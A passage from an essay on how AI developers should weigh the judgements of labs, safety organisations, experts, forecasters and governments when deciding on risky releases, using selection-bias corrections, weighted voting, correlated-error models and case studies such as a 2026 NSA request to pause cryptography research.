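A developer should correct for these biases by modelling how each actor came to be in the group and asking which true value would make the observed estimates most likely. If it instead ignored the builders, the safety organisations or both, it would lose whatever they know.

Suppose actors enter a group only if their estimate is above some threshold c. Write f for the probability density of the errors and F, as before, for the probability that an error is no larger than a given amount. If the true value is V, the density of an estimate x among those who entered is

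f(x − V) / (1 − F(c − V)), for x above c

The denominator is the share of all actors who would have entered. It corrects for those who are missing, and leaving it out means treating the group as a random sample. If people join a group only when their estimate is below c, the denominator is F(c − V) instead.

With normally distributed errors, the most likely V is the one at which the group's expected average matches its observed average, so the developer can read the table above from right to left. If builders average +0.53, the most likely true value is −1, and if safety organisations average −1.53, it is 0. The developer can therefore learn from both groups without either changing its opinion.

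Even after the correction, five estimates from the filtered group of builders carry only about as much information as one from an actor chosen at random, in both of these cases. The builders' expected average is only 0.27 higher for a neutral step than for one worth −1, while the average of five builders typically varies by 0.2 through chance alone.

A developer can also easily be wrong about the filter that determines who builds. If half of the actors with the means build regardless of what they think, the builders' estimates of a neutral step's value average about +0.27. A developer that looked only at that average, and believed all the builders had approved of the step, would infer a true value below −3. It could catch the mistake by looking at the individual estimates, because some builders would admit they thought the step harmful, as several people at Anthropic and OpenAI have done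 about the race they are in.

Counting the abstainers, where possible, is simpler and more reliable. If a developer knows that 100 actors had the means and seriously considered the step, and that they built only if they approved, it needs no estimates. In that case, 16 builders imply a true value of about −1, 50 imply 0 and 84 imply +1. If the developer is taking a vote, it can count each abstainer as a vote against, so the step loses 84 to 16 even though all 16 builders approved. By default, it does not count actors that never had the means or never considered the step as votes against, but it can still ask for their opinions.

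A company can record what employees think of a step before anyone leaves over it. OpenAI could have kept employees' objections to releasing Critical systems, with the reasons and dates, and reviewed them when such a release came up. It could then have dropped the objections that new evidence had answered and still counted the rest, even if every objector had resigned.

The developer can look at how a safety organisation responded to earlier steps. Suppose the organisation objects to 95% of harmful releases and 80% of beneficial ones. It is only about 1.2 times as likely to object to a harmful release as to a beneficial one, but it is four times as likely to stay silent about a beneficial release as about a harmful one. The developer therefore learns much more when the organisation examines a model and does not object than when it objects.

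## Weighing actors by accuracy and by the errors they share

A developer that has corrected for how each group formed must still decide how much weight to give each actor's judgement. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a vote might include everyone whose ability to evaluate the step passes "some threshold of epistemic competence", but they do not say where to set it. Any threshold gives an actor who barely passes the same vote as the best judge in the group, and excludes an actor who barely fails along with those who judge no better than chance. The alternative is to count everyone but give better judges larger votes.

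### How much larger the better judge's vote should be

Suppose each actor says only whether a step is harmful or beneficial, and is right with probability p in either case. An actor that is right 90% of the time objects to 90% of harmful steps and 10% of beneficial ones, so its objection has a likelihood ratio of 9. In general, the ratio is p/(1 − p). If the actors' errors are independent, the developer can multiply their ratios together or, equivalently, add the logarithms. The best weight for each vote is therefore

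w = log(p / (1 − p))

and the group should choose the side with the greater total weight. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, showed that weighted voting of this kind gives a group its best chance of being right, provided that the judges err independently and the two answers are equally likely beforehand. Nitzan and Paroush had found the same weights in 1982, as *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* recounts. If harmful steps are rarer than beneficial ones, or do more damage, the developer adds a constant to one side and leaves the weights alone.

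With natural logarithms, a judge who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, one who is right 90% of the time has 2.2, and one who is right half the time has zero. A judge who is right only 40% of the time has a weight of −0.41, and is as useful as the 60% judge to a developer that knows to reverse the vote.

Giving every judge an equal vote can make a group less accurate than its best member. If one 90% judge and two 60% judges have a vote each, the majority is right only 79% of the time. This counts the cases where the expert is right and at least one of the others agrees, and those where the expert is wrong and both others are right. With the proper weights, the two weaker judges cannot outvote the expert, and the group stays at 90%. Five 60% judges have a combined weight of 2.03, still less than the expert's 2.20. Six have 2.43, so they can overrule the expert if all six disagree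 with it. As a group, six are still less reliable than the expert, since it takes about 40 such judges for a simple majority to be right 90% of the time.

A threshold of 70% would also have solved the problem of the three judges, by leaving the decision to the expert. Thresholds work less well when the weaker judges are fairly accurate. With one 90% judge and four 70% judges, a high threshold again leaves the decision to the expert, for an accuracy of 90%, while a low threshold gives all five equal votes, for an accuracy of 89%. Weighting the votes properly gives 92%, which no threshold can match.

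Two percentage points is a modest gain, and a developer gets it only if it knows how accurate each judge is. Overrating one judge can lower the group's accuracy by much more. A judge believed to be right 99% of the time has a weight of 4.6, which eleven 60% judges together cannot overrule. If that judge is in fact right only 60% of the time, the group of twelve will also be right only 60% of the time, whereas equal votes would have made it right 75% of the time. A developer that cannot tell which judges are more accurate should give them equal votes.

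A developer can still exclude actors it knows to be inaccurate. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and 274 AI forecasting programs. A team of the ten best programs came within 0.26 points per question of the professionals, which is practically level, while a team of all 274 finished 12.08 points behind. Selecting the best programs worked much better than counting all of them, but the organisers could use scored questions to select them, and hardly any actor has a comparable record on AI releases.

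If actors give numerical estimates of a step's value instead of votes, the best weight for each is one over the variance of its errors. If one judge's typical error is 1 and another's is 3, the variances are 1 and 9, so the first judge's estimate should count nine times as much. The weighted average then has a typical error of 0.95. A plain average has a typical error of 1.58, which is worse than using the first judge's estimate alone.

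A developer that can take only plain averages can still set a rough threshold for whom to include. Adding one judge to a group of n equally accurate ones improves the average only if the newcomer's error variance is less than 2 + 1/n times theirs. For a large group, that means a typical error up to about 1.4 times as large as the others'. This limit applies to a single newcomer, and a large enough group of worse judges can still be worth including.

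### Leaving out the less informed

Suppose four well-informed actors have a typical error of 1 in judging a step, twelve less informed ones have a typical error of 2, and all the errors are independent. If the developer weights the sixteen estimates correctly and acts when their average is above zero, it takes 0.4% of steps worth −1 and rejects 0.4% of steps worth +1. If it drops the twelve, it loses information and both figures rise to 2.3%, but it does not become more inclined to release or to hold back.

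Leaving out less informed actors therefore causes bias only if being uninformed is correlated with a particular verdict, rather than merely with lower accuracy. They might be less accurate because nobody has shown them the test results, which is easier to fix than a lack of skill.

In AI it seems to. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and received 111 replies. About two-thirds came from academics, 16% from people in industry and 9% from safety researchers. Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety, then rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5. Most knew little about safety research. For example, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue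 some of the same means, such as keeping themselves running.

Respondents who knew less about AI safety were less worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a weak correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, accounting for about 5% of the variation in the answers. On average, respondents leaned very slightly towards thinking the risks overstated, at 3.13 where 3 is neutral. The correlation implies an average of roughly 2.7 among the 21% who knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, so a developer that used such knowledge as an entry test would reverse the group's verdict.

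Whether the test would also improve the verdict depends on why people who know the vocabulary are more worried. If they became worried because they had studied the arguments, the test removes mistakes. If they learned the vocabulary because they were already worried, it introduces the same selection bias that affects safety organisations. Field suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. But each survey respondent also read a randomly chosen short text, either a warning about technology or a news article that didn't mention catastrophe, and neither text changed their views much. This is only weak evidence against Field's explanation, because a few minutes' reading teaches people much less than studying the subject would.

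A test of machine learning knowledge would have the opposite effect, since the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about the subject. A developer that wants a competence test should therefore choose it before knowing how those who pass would vote. The test could also require some knowledge of both fields, or give partial weight to people who know only one, because judging a release requires understanding how current models behave and how more capable ones might fail.

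### When judges make the same mistake

Weighting actors as if their errors were independent can produce far too much confidence. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* imagines ten organisations, each right 90% of the time, of which nine judge a step harmful and one judges it beneficial. The favourable judgement cancels one of the others, and the remaining eight give odds of about 43 million to one that the step is harmful. The nine organisations' agreement doesn't justify that confidence, because they may all have read the same mistaken report. If a shared mistake misleads the whole group 5% of the time, its agreement cannot justify odds better than 19 to 1, however many organisations join.

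For numerical estimates, it helps to split each actor's error into a part that everyone shares and a part of its own. Averaging cancels out the separate parts but leaves the shared part untouched. Write r for the correlation between any two actors' errors, which here is the shared part's fraction of the error variance. The average of n equally accurate estimates then has a variance of (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of a single estimate. An average of m independent estimates would have a variance of 1/m, so the n actors carry as much information as this many independent ones:

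effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied this equivalence and how dependence limits precision. If every pair of sources has the same positive correlation r, the effective number of independent sources cannot exceed 1/r.

| Number of actors | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
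| 5 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,171 | 92 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 100 | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

Shared errors also weaken the unilateralist's curse, because a group of actors that make the same mistakes is less likely to include one that is too optimistic. When five actors decide alone about a step worth −1, a correlation of 0.5 between their errors reduces the chance that at least one goes ahead from 58% to 41%. But the same correlation removes much of the benefit of consulting one another. If the five act on their average estimate, it raises the chance of taking the harmful step from 1% to 10%.

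A developer looking for more opinions should therefore look outside the groups it has already heard from. A hundred employees whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.98 independent judges, and a second hundred would raise the total by only 0.01. One outsider as accurate as a single employee, with errors independent of theirs, would raise it by 1. Even an outsider whose typical error is ten times as large would add 0.01, as much as the second hundred employees. An actor's weight depends only on its own accuracy unless actors share errors, in which case it also depends on which other actors are counted.

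Frontier labs can easily make the same mistakes because they train similar models by similar methods, rely on many of the same benchmarks and hire one another's staff. John Schulman, for example, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and was chief scientist of Thinking Machines by July 2026. A developer that consulted all three companies over those years could have counted his opinion as three independent ones.

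Safety organisations often depend on the same few funders and learned the case for concern from the same writings. Field's sample included about ten safety researchers, most of whom had come through one fellowship, the Cambridge ERA:AI programme, which also supported the survey. If the errors of these ten or so researchers have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the group counts as fewer than two independent judges.

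With the same correlation, five labs would be worth about 1.7 independent judges, and so would five safety organisations. If the two groups shared no errors with each other, and the developer had corrected for how each group formed, the ten together would be worth about 3.3 independent judges, compared with about 1.8 for ten labs.

None of these correlations has been measured. Agreement alone does not show that actors share an error, since they may agree because they are all correct. The developer learns more by asking what each one relies on. Two organisations that ran separate tests and found the same weakness in a model deserve more weight together than two that cite the same test. When several actors rely on one argument, the developer can assess it once and then give little weight to how many actors repeat it.

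### 1,171 signatures

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter that employees of frontier AI companies signed in July, had 1,171 signatories. It notes that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. The signatories see a real risk that capabilities will then grow faster than people can understand or control them, and they say every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing that research deliberately.

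By the formula, the 1,171 signatories could amount to 92 independent judges or to two. A more realistic calculation would assume that colleagues share more errors than people at different companies do. Suppose the signatories came in equal numbers from five companies, and their errors had a correlation of 0.5 between colleagues and 0.1 between people at different companies. They would then count as between five and six independent judges, compared with two if they all worked for one company. On these assumptions, having signatories from several rival companies matters much more than having over a thousand of them.

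The signatories' reasons give some idea of how much their judgments have in common. All of them agreed to the same text, and most had presumably watched the same models improve. But the 76 who added personal comments gave differing reasons. Dawn Song of Meta cited results from CyberGym and ExploitGym, two tests in which AI agents found and exploited weaknesses in real software. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, feared that efforts to reduce the risks would fall behind the models. Stephanie Chan of Google said she had worked in the field for a decade and had been repeatedly surprised in recent years by how fast it moved. A developer could check the results Song cited for itself, and would probably learn more from them than from another hundred signatures.

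Counting the signatories as opponents of any particular release would also be a mistake. Schulman signed in the same year that Thinking Machines decided to publish the weights of its Inkling models. Someone can want governments to be able to slow automated research and still think that publishing a given model would do good. For a decision about a model's weights, a signature's likelihood ratio is probably close to 1, and even many independent signatures would then provide little evidence. The statement is much more relevant to a decision to automate a company's own research. Even there, a developer would want to know how many employees had read the statement and declined to sign.

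### Who has judged AI well so far

The Forecasting Research Institute has compared several of the groups a developer might consult. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in those subjects, and the others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events over short periods.

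The typical AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, while the typical superforecaster gave 2.1%. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* quotes estimates for human extinction caused by AI of 3% from the experts and 0.38% from the superforecasters. A developer's view of a risky step could depend heavily on which group it trusted.

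The outcomes known so far do not settle the matter. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. On those questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant, at about the third percentile. This supports giving an individual member of the public less weight as a forecaster, but it does not establish what opinion polls can contribute.

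On AI alone, the experts did better. On four questions about progress on well-known tests, they gave what happened an average chance of 24.6%, against 9.7% for the superforecasters. In July 2025, for example, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had put the chance of that at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%. Multiplying the results for the four questions favours the experts by a ratio of 65. But the questions were hardly independent, since rapid improvement in language models settled all of them. If they count as a single observation, the ratio is only about 3.

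The experts' advantage may also have come from a general tendency to expect fast progress in their own fields. In climate technology, the same tendency made experts less accurate than superforecasters. The experts expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts were also less accurate about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Optimism about technology happened to be right in AI, so the AI results are weaker evidence of superior judgement than they first appear.

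Both groups underestimated AI by a wide margin, so combining their forecasts could not have corrected the error. But across all the resolved questions, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, because many of the participants' separate errors cancelled out.

The kind of expert a developer chooses seems to matter less. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who regularly answer surveys about AI, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at frontier companies and policy specialists. On questions about AI's progress and effects, the differences between these groups were small and rarely statistically significant. Disagreement between individual experts was much larger and accounted for 51% of the total variation in the forecasts, while each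 expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. Because an expert's profession is a poor guide to their forecasts on these questions, a developer that selects experts from each profession may not be getting very different opinions.

Individual answers could be far apart. Murphy and colleagues asked how much of the sales revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI. A quarter of the experts expected more than half, and another quarter expected less than 10%. A developer that consulted only one or two of them could have heard either answer.

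Later surveys of the panel suggest that the experts and superforecasters are moving closer together as evidence comes in. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares how 264 people rated AI's likely impact by 2040, first in 2025 and again in 2026. On the rating scale, 8 is a technology as important as electricity. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, roughly halving the gap.

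In the same 2026 survey, experts and superforecasters agreed closely with each other, but both underestimated the pace of AI progress. They were forecasting a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of the longest software task a model can complete with 80% reliability. Task length is the time a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey began in April. The typical expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the typical superforecaster expected 3.5. In May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

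### Why a good record may not carry over to catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between tournament participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on the long-term risks. The most accurate quarter of participants did not hold distinctive views about the dangers of this century, so accuracy on the resolved questions gives little help in choosing between 12% and 2.1%.

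The resolved questions may also have rewarded participants for expecting little change. Many concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Individual participants failed to beat simple rules that predict no change or continue the current trend. Someone who thinks dramatic events are improbable will score well on such questions, whether from good judgement or from a reluctance to imagine anything new. A catastrophe caused by AI would break with the past, so a forecaster with that reluctance would be likely to miss it.

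Waiting to see which group was right will not help much either. If the century ends without an AI catastrophe, that outcome will favour the superforecasters' estimate of 2.1% over the experts' 12% by a ratio of only 1.1. A catastrophe would favour the experts' estimate by a ratio of nearly 6, but too late for anyone to use the result in deciding what to release.

More discussion might bring the two sides together, but so far it has not. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a project with 22 participants who disagreed about the danger. The concerned participants, all experts in the field, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Participants spent 25 to 100 hours on the project and learned to summarise each other's arguments well, so ignorance of the other side's case probably does not explain the disagreement that remained.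 A developer cannot count on a meeting before a release to resolve it.

A developer can divide the question into how fast AI will progress and how likely very capable AI is to cause a catastrophe, and weigh people differently on each part. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in the panel's survey of May and June 2026, the typical expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. The experts have some record of forecasting the speed of progress, and the tournament gives a modest reason to prefer their forecasts of it. Nobody has a record on the second part, so there a developer has less reason to rank the groups and should give more weight to having judges with different sources of error.

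Smaller disasters could provide a partial test. The same survey asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The typical expert put the chance at 62%, the typical superforecaster at 70% and the typical member of the public at 35%. The superforecasters gave a higher chance than the experts, although in 2022 they had given a lower chance of catastrophe. The panels and years differ, but one possible explanation is that superforecasters expect serious accidents but doubt that these would grow into something that kills a tenth of humanity. If such events begin to happen, forecasts of how far the damage spreads would be more relevant to catastrophic risk than forecasts of benchmark scores.

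AI forecasters face the same limitation. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how their performance declines on other kinds. Conditional forecasts, which estimate how one event would change the chances of another, are among the open problems. A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights needs a conditional forecast of how much more harm would follow from publishing them than from withholding them.

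A developer can collect more relevant evidence of accuracy from its own releases. Before each one, it could ask the actors it consults how soon somebody will remove the safeguards, whether defenders will repair a certain class of weakness within three months, or when a rival will publish an equally capable model. It would have answers within a year, but a short record can make an actor look more accurate than it is. An actor that got ten out of ten right would have p = 1 and, by the formula, infinite weight. A standard correction is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which makes the actor right 11 times in 12 and gives it a weight of 2.4. With the same correction, an actor that got eight out of ten right would have a weight of 1.1, so it would take three such actors to overrule the one with the perfect record.

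## Actors with private information and actors without it

An actor can misjudge a step because it lacks expertise (the skill to judge the evidence) or access (the chance to see it). A first-rate cryptographer who knows nothing of an AI company's unpublished results lacks access, while a manager at the company who has read every result but cannot follow the mathematics lacks expertise.

The cryptographer and the manager may be equally inaccurate. Suppose that not having seen the company's results adds an error with a typical size of 2 to an actor's estimate, that lacking expertise adds another of the same size, and that having either one reduces its part of the error to 0.5. Both then have a typical error of about 2.1. If the company shows the cryptographer its results, that error falls to 0.7 in an afternoon, while the manager would need years of study to improve as much.

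Outsiders who lack the same evidence also tend to make similar errors. In this example, the missing evidence accounts for 94% of the variance of the cryptographer's error. If other cryptographers lack the same results, the correlation between their errors is 0.94. By the formula for the effective number, a hundred of them then provide little more information than one. A developer that keeps its results secret therefore gains little by polling more people who have not seen them.

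### When it is better to abstain

Outsiders who know that others are better informed may do best to let them decide. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995), in *The Swing Voter's Curse*, proved this for elections, even when voting is no burden. In their example, voters choose between the status quo and an alternative whose cost is uncertain. Everyone prefers the alternative only if its cost is low. At least one voter knows the cost, and the rest think it is 90% likely to be high.

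Uninformed voters should abstain and let the informed decide, even though they are nearly sure that the status quo is better. One vote changes the result only if the others are almost evenly split. If the other uninformed voters all back the status quo, a near-tie can occur only when informed voters have backed the alternative, which they do only if its cost is low. An uninformed vote for the status quo therefore changes the result only when the alternative is better. The uninformed can't solve this by all switching to the alternative, because each would then have a reason to switch back.

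Suppose one developer has tested a model and knows whether releasing it would do good. Two academics have not seen the tests and think a release is 90% likely to be harmful. If all three vote, the academics always block the release, so the group is wrong in the 10% of cases where releasing the model would have been beneficial. The error rate falls to 5% if only one academic votes and a coin settles ties, and to zero if both abstain.

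That result holds only if the developer knows the truth and wants what the academics want. Feddersen and Pesendorfer also allow for partisans, who vote for the same side whatever the facts, and then abstaining may be a mistake. Suppose the voters are an informed and impartial lab, a second lab that would release the model whatever the tests showed, and an academic who knows this about the labs but knows nothing about the model. If the academic abstains, the labs split over every harmful release, and the coin toss that breaks ties lets half of them through. If the academic always votes against release, that vote cancels the second lab's, and the impartial lab decides every case correctly.

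Kim and Fey (2005) found that when voters want opposite things in the same circumstances, the candidate a minority prefers may be almost sure to win, leaving as many as two-thirds of the voters dissatisfied. An outsider thinking of leaving a release decision to better-informed actors should therefore first ask what those actors want.

Few people know everything or nothing, which further limits the case for abstaining. *Information and Voting* (McMurray 2009) models voters whose information varies in quality and finds that only the least informed should abstain. A substantial share should vote however many experts there are, because their judgements still add information. Participants in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2009) acted as if they understood the curse, although they did not fully adjust for it.

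### The firm next door

Feddersen and Pesendorfer compare their idea to auctions of oil leases, in which a bidder wins only if every rival thought the lease worth less. Hendricks and Porter, in *An Empirical Study of an Auction with Asymmetric Information* (1988), measured what happens in such auctions when some bidders know more than others. They examined the US government's 1959 to 1969 sales of drilling rights off Louisiana and Texas, focusing on tracts next to ones where a company had already found a deposit. The government sold 144 of these tracts, and they analysed the 114 that bordered federal tracts leased earlier.

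A firm that held a neighbouring tract knew from its own drilling what the tract up for auction probably contained. Other firms had to rely on seismic surveys and whatever production they could observe. Firms submitted sealed bids, and the highest won. Hendricks and Porter used production records up to 1980 to estimate what each tract had been worth.

| Who bid | Who won | Tracts | Winner's average profit after paying the bid |
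|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours only | Neighbour | 35 | $6.76 million (1972 dollars) |
| Both | Neighbour | 24 | Also large |
| Both | Outsider | 36 | Positive |
| Outsiders only | Outsider | 19 | Significantly negative |

Neighbours' profits came to about 44% of the value of the tracts, while outsiders roughly broke even overall. Neighbours earned the same whether or not outsiders bid. Outsiders made money on the tracts they won against a neighbour's bid and lost money on the tracts where no neighbour had bid.

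The size of neighbours' bids, together with public facts such as a tract's acreage, accounted for 64% of the variation in the tracts' profitability. The size of outsiders' bids, with the same public facts, accounted for only 15%. Using both sets of bids raised the figure to 70%. Hendricks and Porter judged the increase from 64% statistically insignificant, but they seem to have compared their test result of 3.22 with the wrong threshold, 3.71 instead of about 2.2, so outsiders' bids probably did contain a little information that neighbours' bids lacked.

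In the model of the unilateralist's curse, restraint by a better-informed actor is also stronger evidence that a step is harmful than restraint by an outsider. An actor with a typical error of 0.5 is 43 times as likely to hold back from a step worth −1 as from one worth +1. For an actor with a typical error of 3, the ratio is only 1.7. About seven such outsiders would have to hold back, for independent reasons, to provide as much evidence as the one insider.

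Two features of the oil auctions limit the comparison. Neighbours probably coordinated, since fewer than a quarter of the 74 tracts with several neighbours drew more than one neighbour's bid, so a neighbour's absence was a bad sign about a tract only when no other neighbour bid either. Oil firms also wanted any tract that would make money, so their restraint clearly indicated that they expected a tract to be unprofitable. An AI developer that tests a model and shelves it, by contrast, may have found that the model is dangerous or only that it costs too much to run.

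A developer considering a release lacks private information that a rival has if the rival has already tested a similar model and decided not to release it. Governments may know things that no developer does, because they can combine several companies' results with classified intelligence. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several. Academics and safety organisations often see neither the companies' results nor the government's, and may not even learn that a better-informed actor has held back.

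### A request without reasons

In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. According to VandeHei, the labs had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

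Besides discretion, the NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. Faisal (2026) relays this account from anonymous sources in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. Faisal's *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's since November, and that OpenAI had paused too. But VandeHei found it unclear whether every lab had complied, and the joint statement did not mention a pause. On 8 December the NSA pushed back on the reports, according to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026).

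If the Reuters account is right and the three labs stopped only because the NSA asked them to, there was one judgement against continuing, the NSA's. A fourth developer that heard about the pauses might have counted four, one for each lab and one for the agency.

Part of that judgement also came from the labs. They had told the NSA about the weaknesses, so they learned nothing new from its alarm about the mathematics unless its own code-breakers had found something further. The NSA was more likely to know things the labs didn't about foreign governments. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work and use it. The labs therefore had most to learn from the NSA about espionage, and could rely more on their own researchers and outside cryptographers for the mathematics.

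When an agency cannot give its reasons, a developer has to estimate how much more likely the request would be if the research were harmful than if it were harmless. Suppose the agency judges correctly 95% of the time, but there is some chance it would make the request whatever it found, perhaps out of habitual caution or to keep the weaknesses for its own use. The table shows how much the request should change the estimate of a developer that previously thought the research 20% likely to be harmful.

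| Chance the agency would ask regardless | Likelihood ratio of the request | Probability of harm after the request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 83% |
| 10% | 6.6 | 62% |
| 20% | 4.0 | 50% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 32% |

Even a small chance that the agency would ask regardless removes most of the request's weight as evidence, and greater accuracy does little to restore it. If that chance is 20%, even a request from an agency that never made a mistake would have a likelihood ratio of only 5.

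The NSA's history gives some grounds for suspicion. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The New Crypto Wars*, cites Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard method of generating random numbers. In 2007, two researchers showed that anyone who knew a secret relationship between its parameters could predict its output. Documents leaked in 2013 described NSA efforts to influence commercial cryptography in order to exploit it. Hinchcliffe also gives evidence against the suspicion. In October 2026, Anthropic traced the unexplained numbers behind a different set of NSA-supplied parameters to an ordinary generator started with timestamps, which makes deliberate sabotage less plausible in that case. The government had also publicly called for a faster move to newer cryptography, which would stop the NSA, as well as others, from exploiting the weaknesses.

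The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the NSA, speaking alone, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. On the same day, three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a joint statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The two statements can both be true, but outsiders could not tell from them how urgent a pause was.

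The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won a Turing Award for work on the foundations of the field, argued in the article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that the research should not be slowed. Goldwasser did support care in disclosing discoveries and closer coordination with security agencies. Goldwasser's reasons were that cryptography earns trust by surviving attacks, that nobody can assume mathematics will stay inside one country or a few labs, and that adversaries will keep looking whatever legitimate researchers do. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

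Goldwasser argued from public evidence, but these points depend little on the secret details, so a lack of access is a poor reason to discount them. Two labs found weaknesses separately, which also supports the claim that such discoveries will spread. Outsiders have more difficulty judging whether these particular weaknesses justified an exception.

The case for a pause depends largely on what it would add to keeping the methods secret. Anthropic and OpenAI had brought forward the replacement of their own vulnerable systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Withholding the methods already gives them and other defenders some time, because rivals have to rediscover the weaknesses. Pausing the research would also prevent the theft of future discoveries, but defenders would get no early warning of the weaknesses those discoveries would have revealed. The NSA may well know more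 about the risk of theft, while cryptographers can judge how useful the warning would be.

A developer can also change how much weight it gives a request over time. A 50% probability of harm may justify pausing for a month, since the developer can end the pause whenever it likes. During that month, the agency could explain its reasons to a few of the developer's employees with security clearances, who could report whether the reasons convinced them without repeating them. If the agency refused, the developer should think it more likely that the agency would have made the request regardless of the risk, and give the request less weight.

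### Ignorance that the developer created

A developer decides who sees its test results, so it can withhold them from its critics and then discount the critics as uninformed. The discount would be statistically sound, since people who have not seen the results make larger errors, but the developer caused those errors by withholding the results. If it withheld enough, it would be the only informed party judging its own release.

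The swing voter's curse does not justify excluding critics because they lack private information. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's uninformed voters choose to abstain because they know that the informed independents share their aims. A developer that excludes its critics makes that choice for them, even though they may doubt its aims.

Critics can also treat secrecy as some evidence of alarming results, because a developer whose tests went well usually gains by publishing them. If developers publish 80% of reassuring results and 30% of alarming ones, for example, they withhold alarming results 3.5 times as often as reassuring ones. It is then reasonable to object to a release because the developer will not show its results. The developer already knows the results, so it learns nothing new about the model from this objection, but it does learn that it should show them to somebody.

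The natural remedy is to give more actors access to the information before counting their judgements. Bostrom and colleagues call sharing data and reasoning "a first line of defense" against the unilateralist's curse. In the earlier example of four well-informed actors and twelve less informed ones, the group took 0.4% of steps worth −1 when it weighted all sixteen judgements properly. If seeing the results makes the twelve as accurate as the other four, the figure falls to 0.003%.

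That last figure assumes their errors stay independent, which is unlikely once everyone has read the same report. A correlation of 0.1 would raise it to 0.6%, slightly worse than before the results were shared. A developer can keep more of the benefit by recording outsiders' opinions before showing them anything, and by letting some of them test the model themselves instead of reading about the developer's tests.

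Sharing is most difficult when the information is itself dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of the group want to keep the discovery secret, but one mentions it at a conference and the details soon spread. Everyone who learns such a secret becomes a capable actor, because they could release it alone. If each person has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 10% when ten people know and about 63% when a hundred do. Adding reviewers may improve the judgment about whether to release the information, but it also makes a release more likely whatever they conclude.

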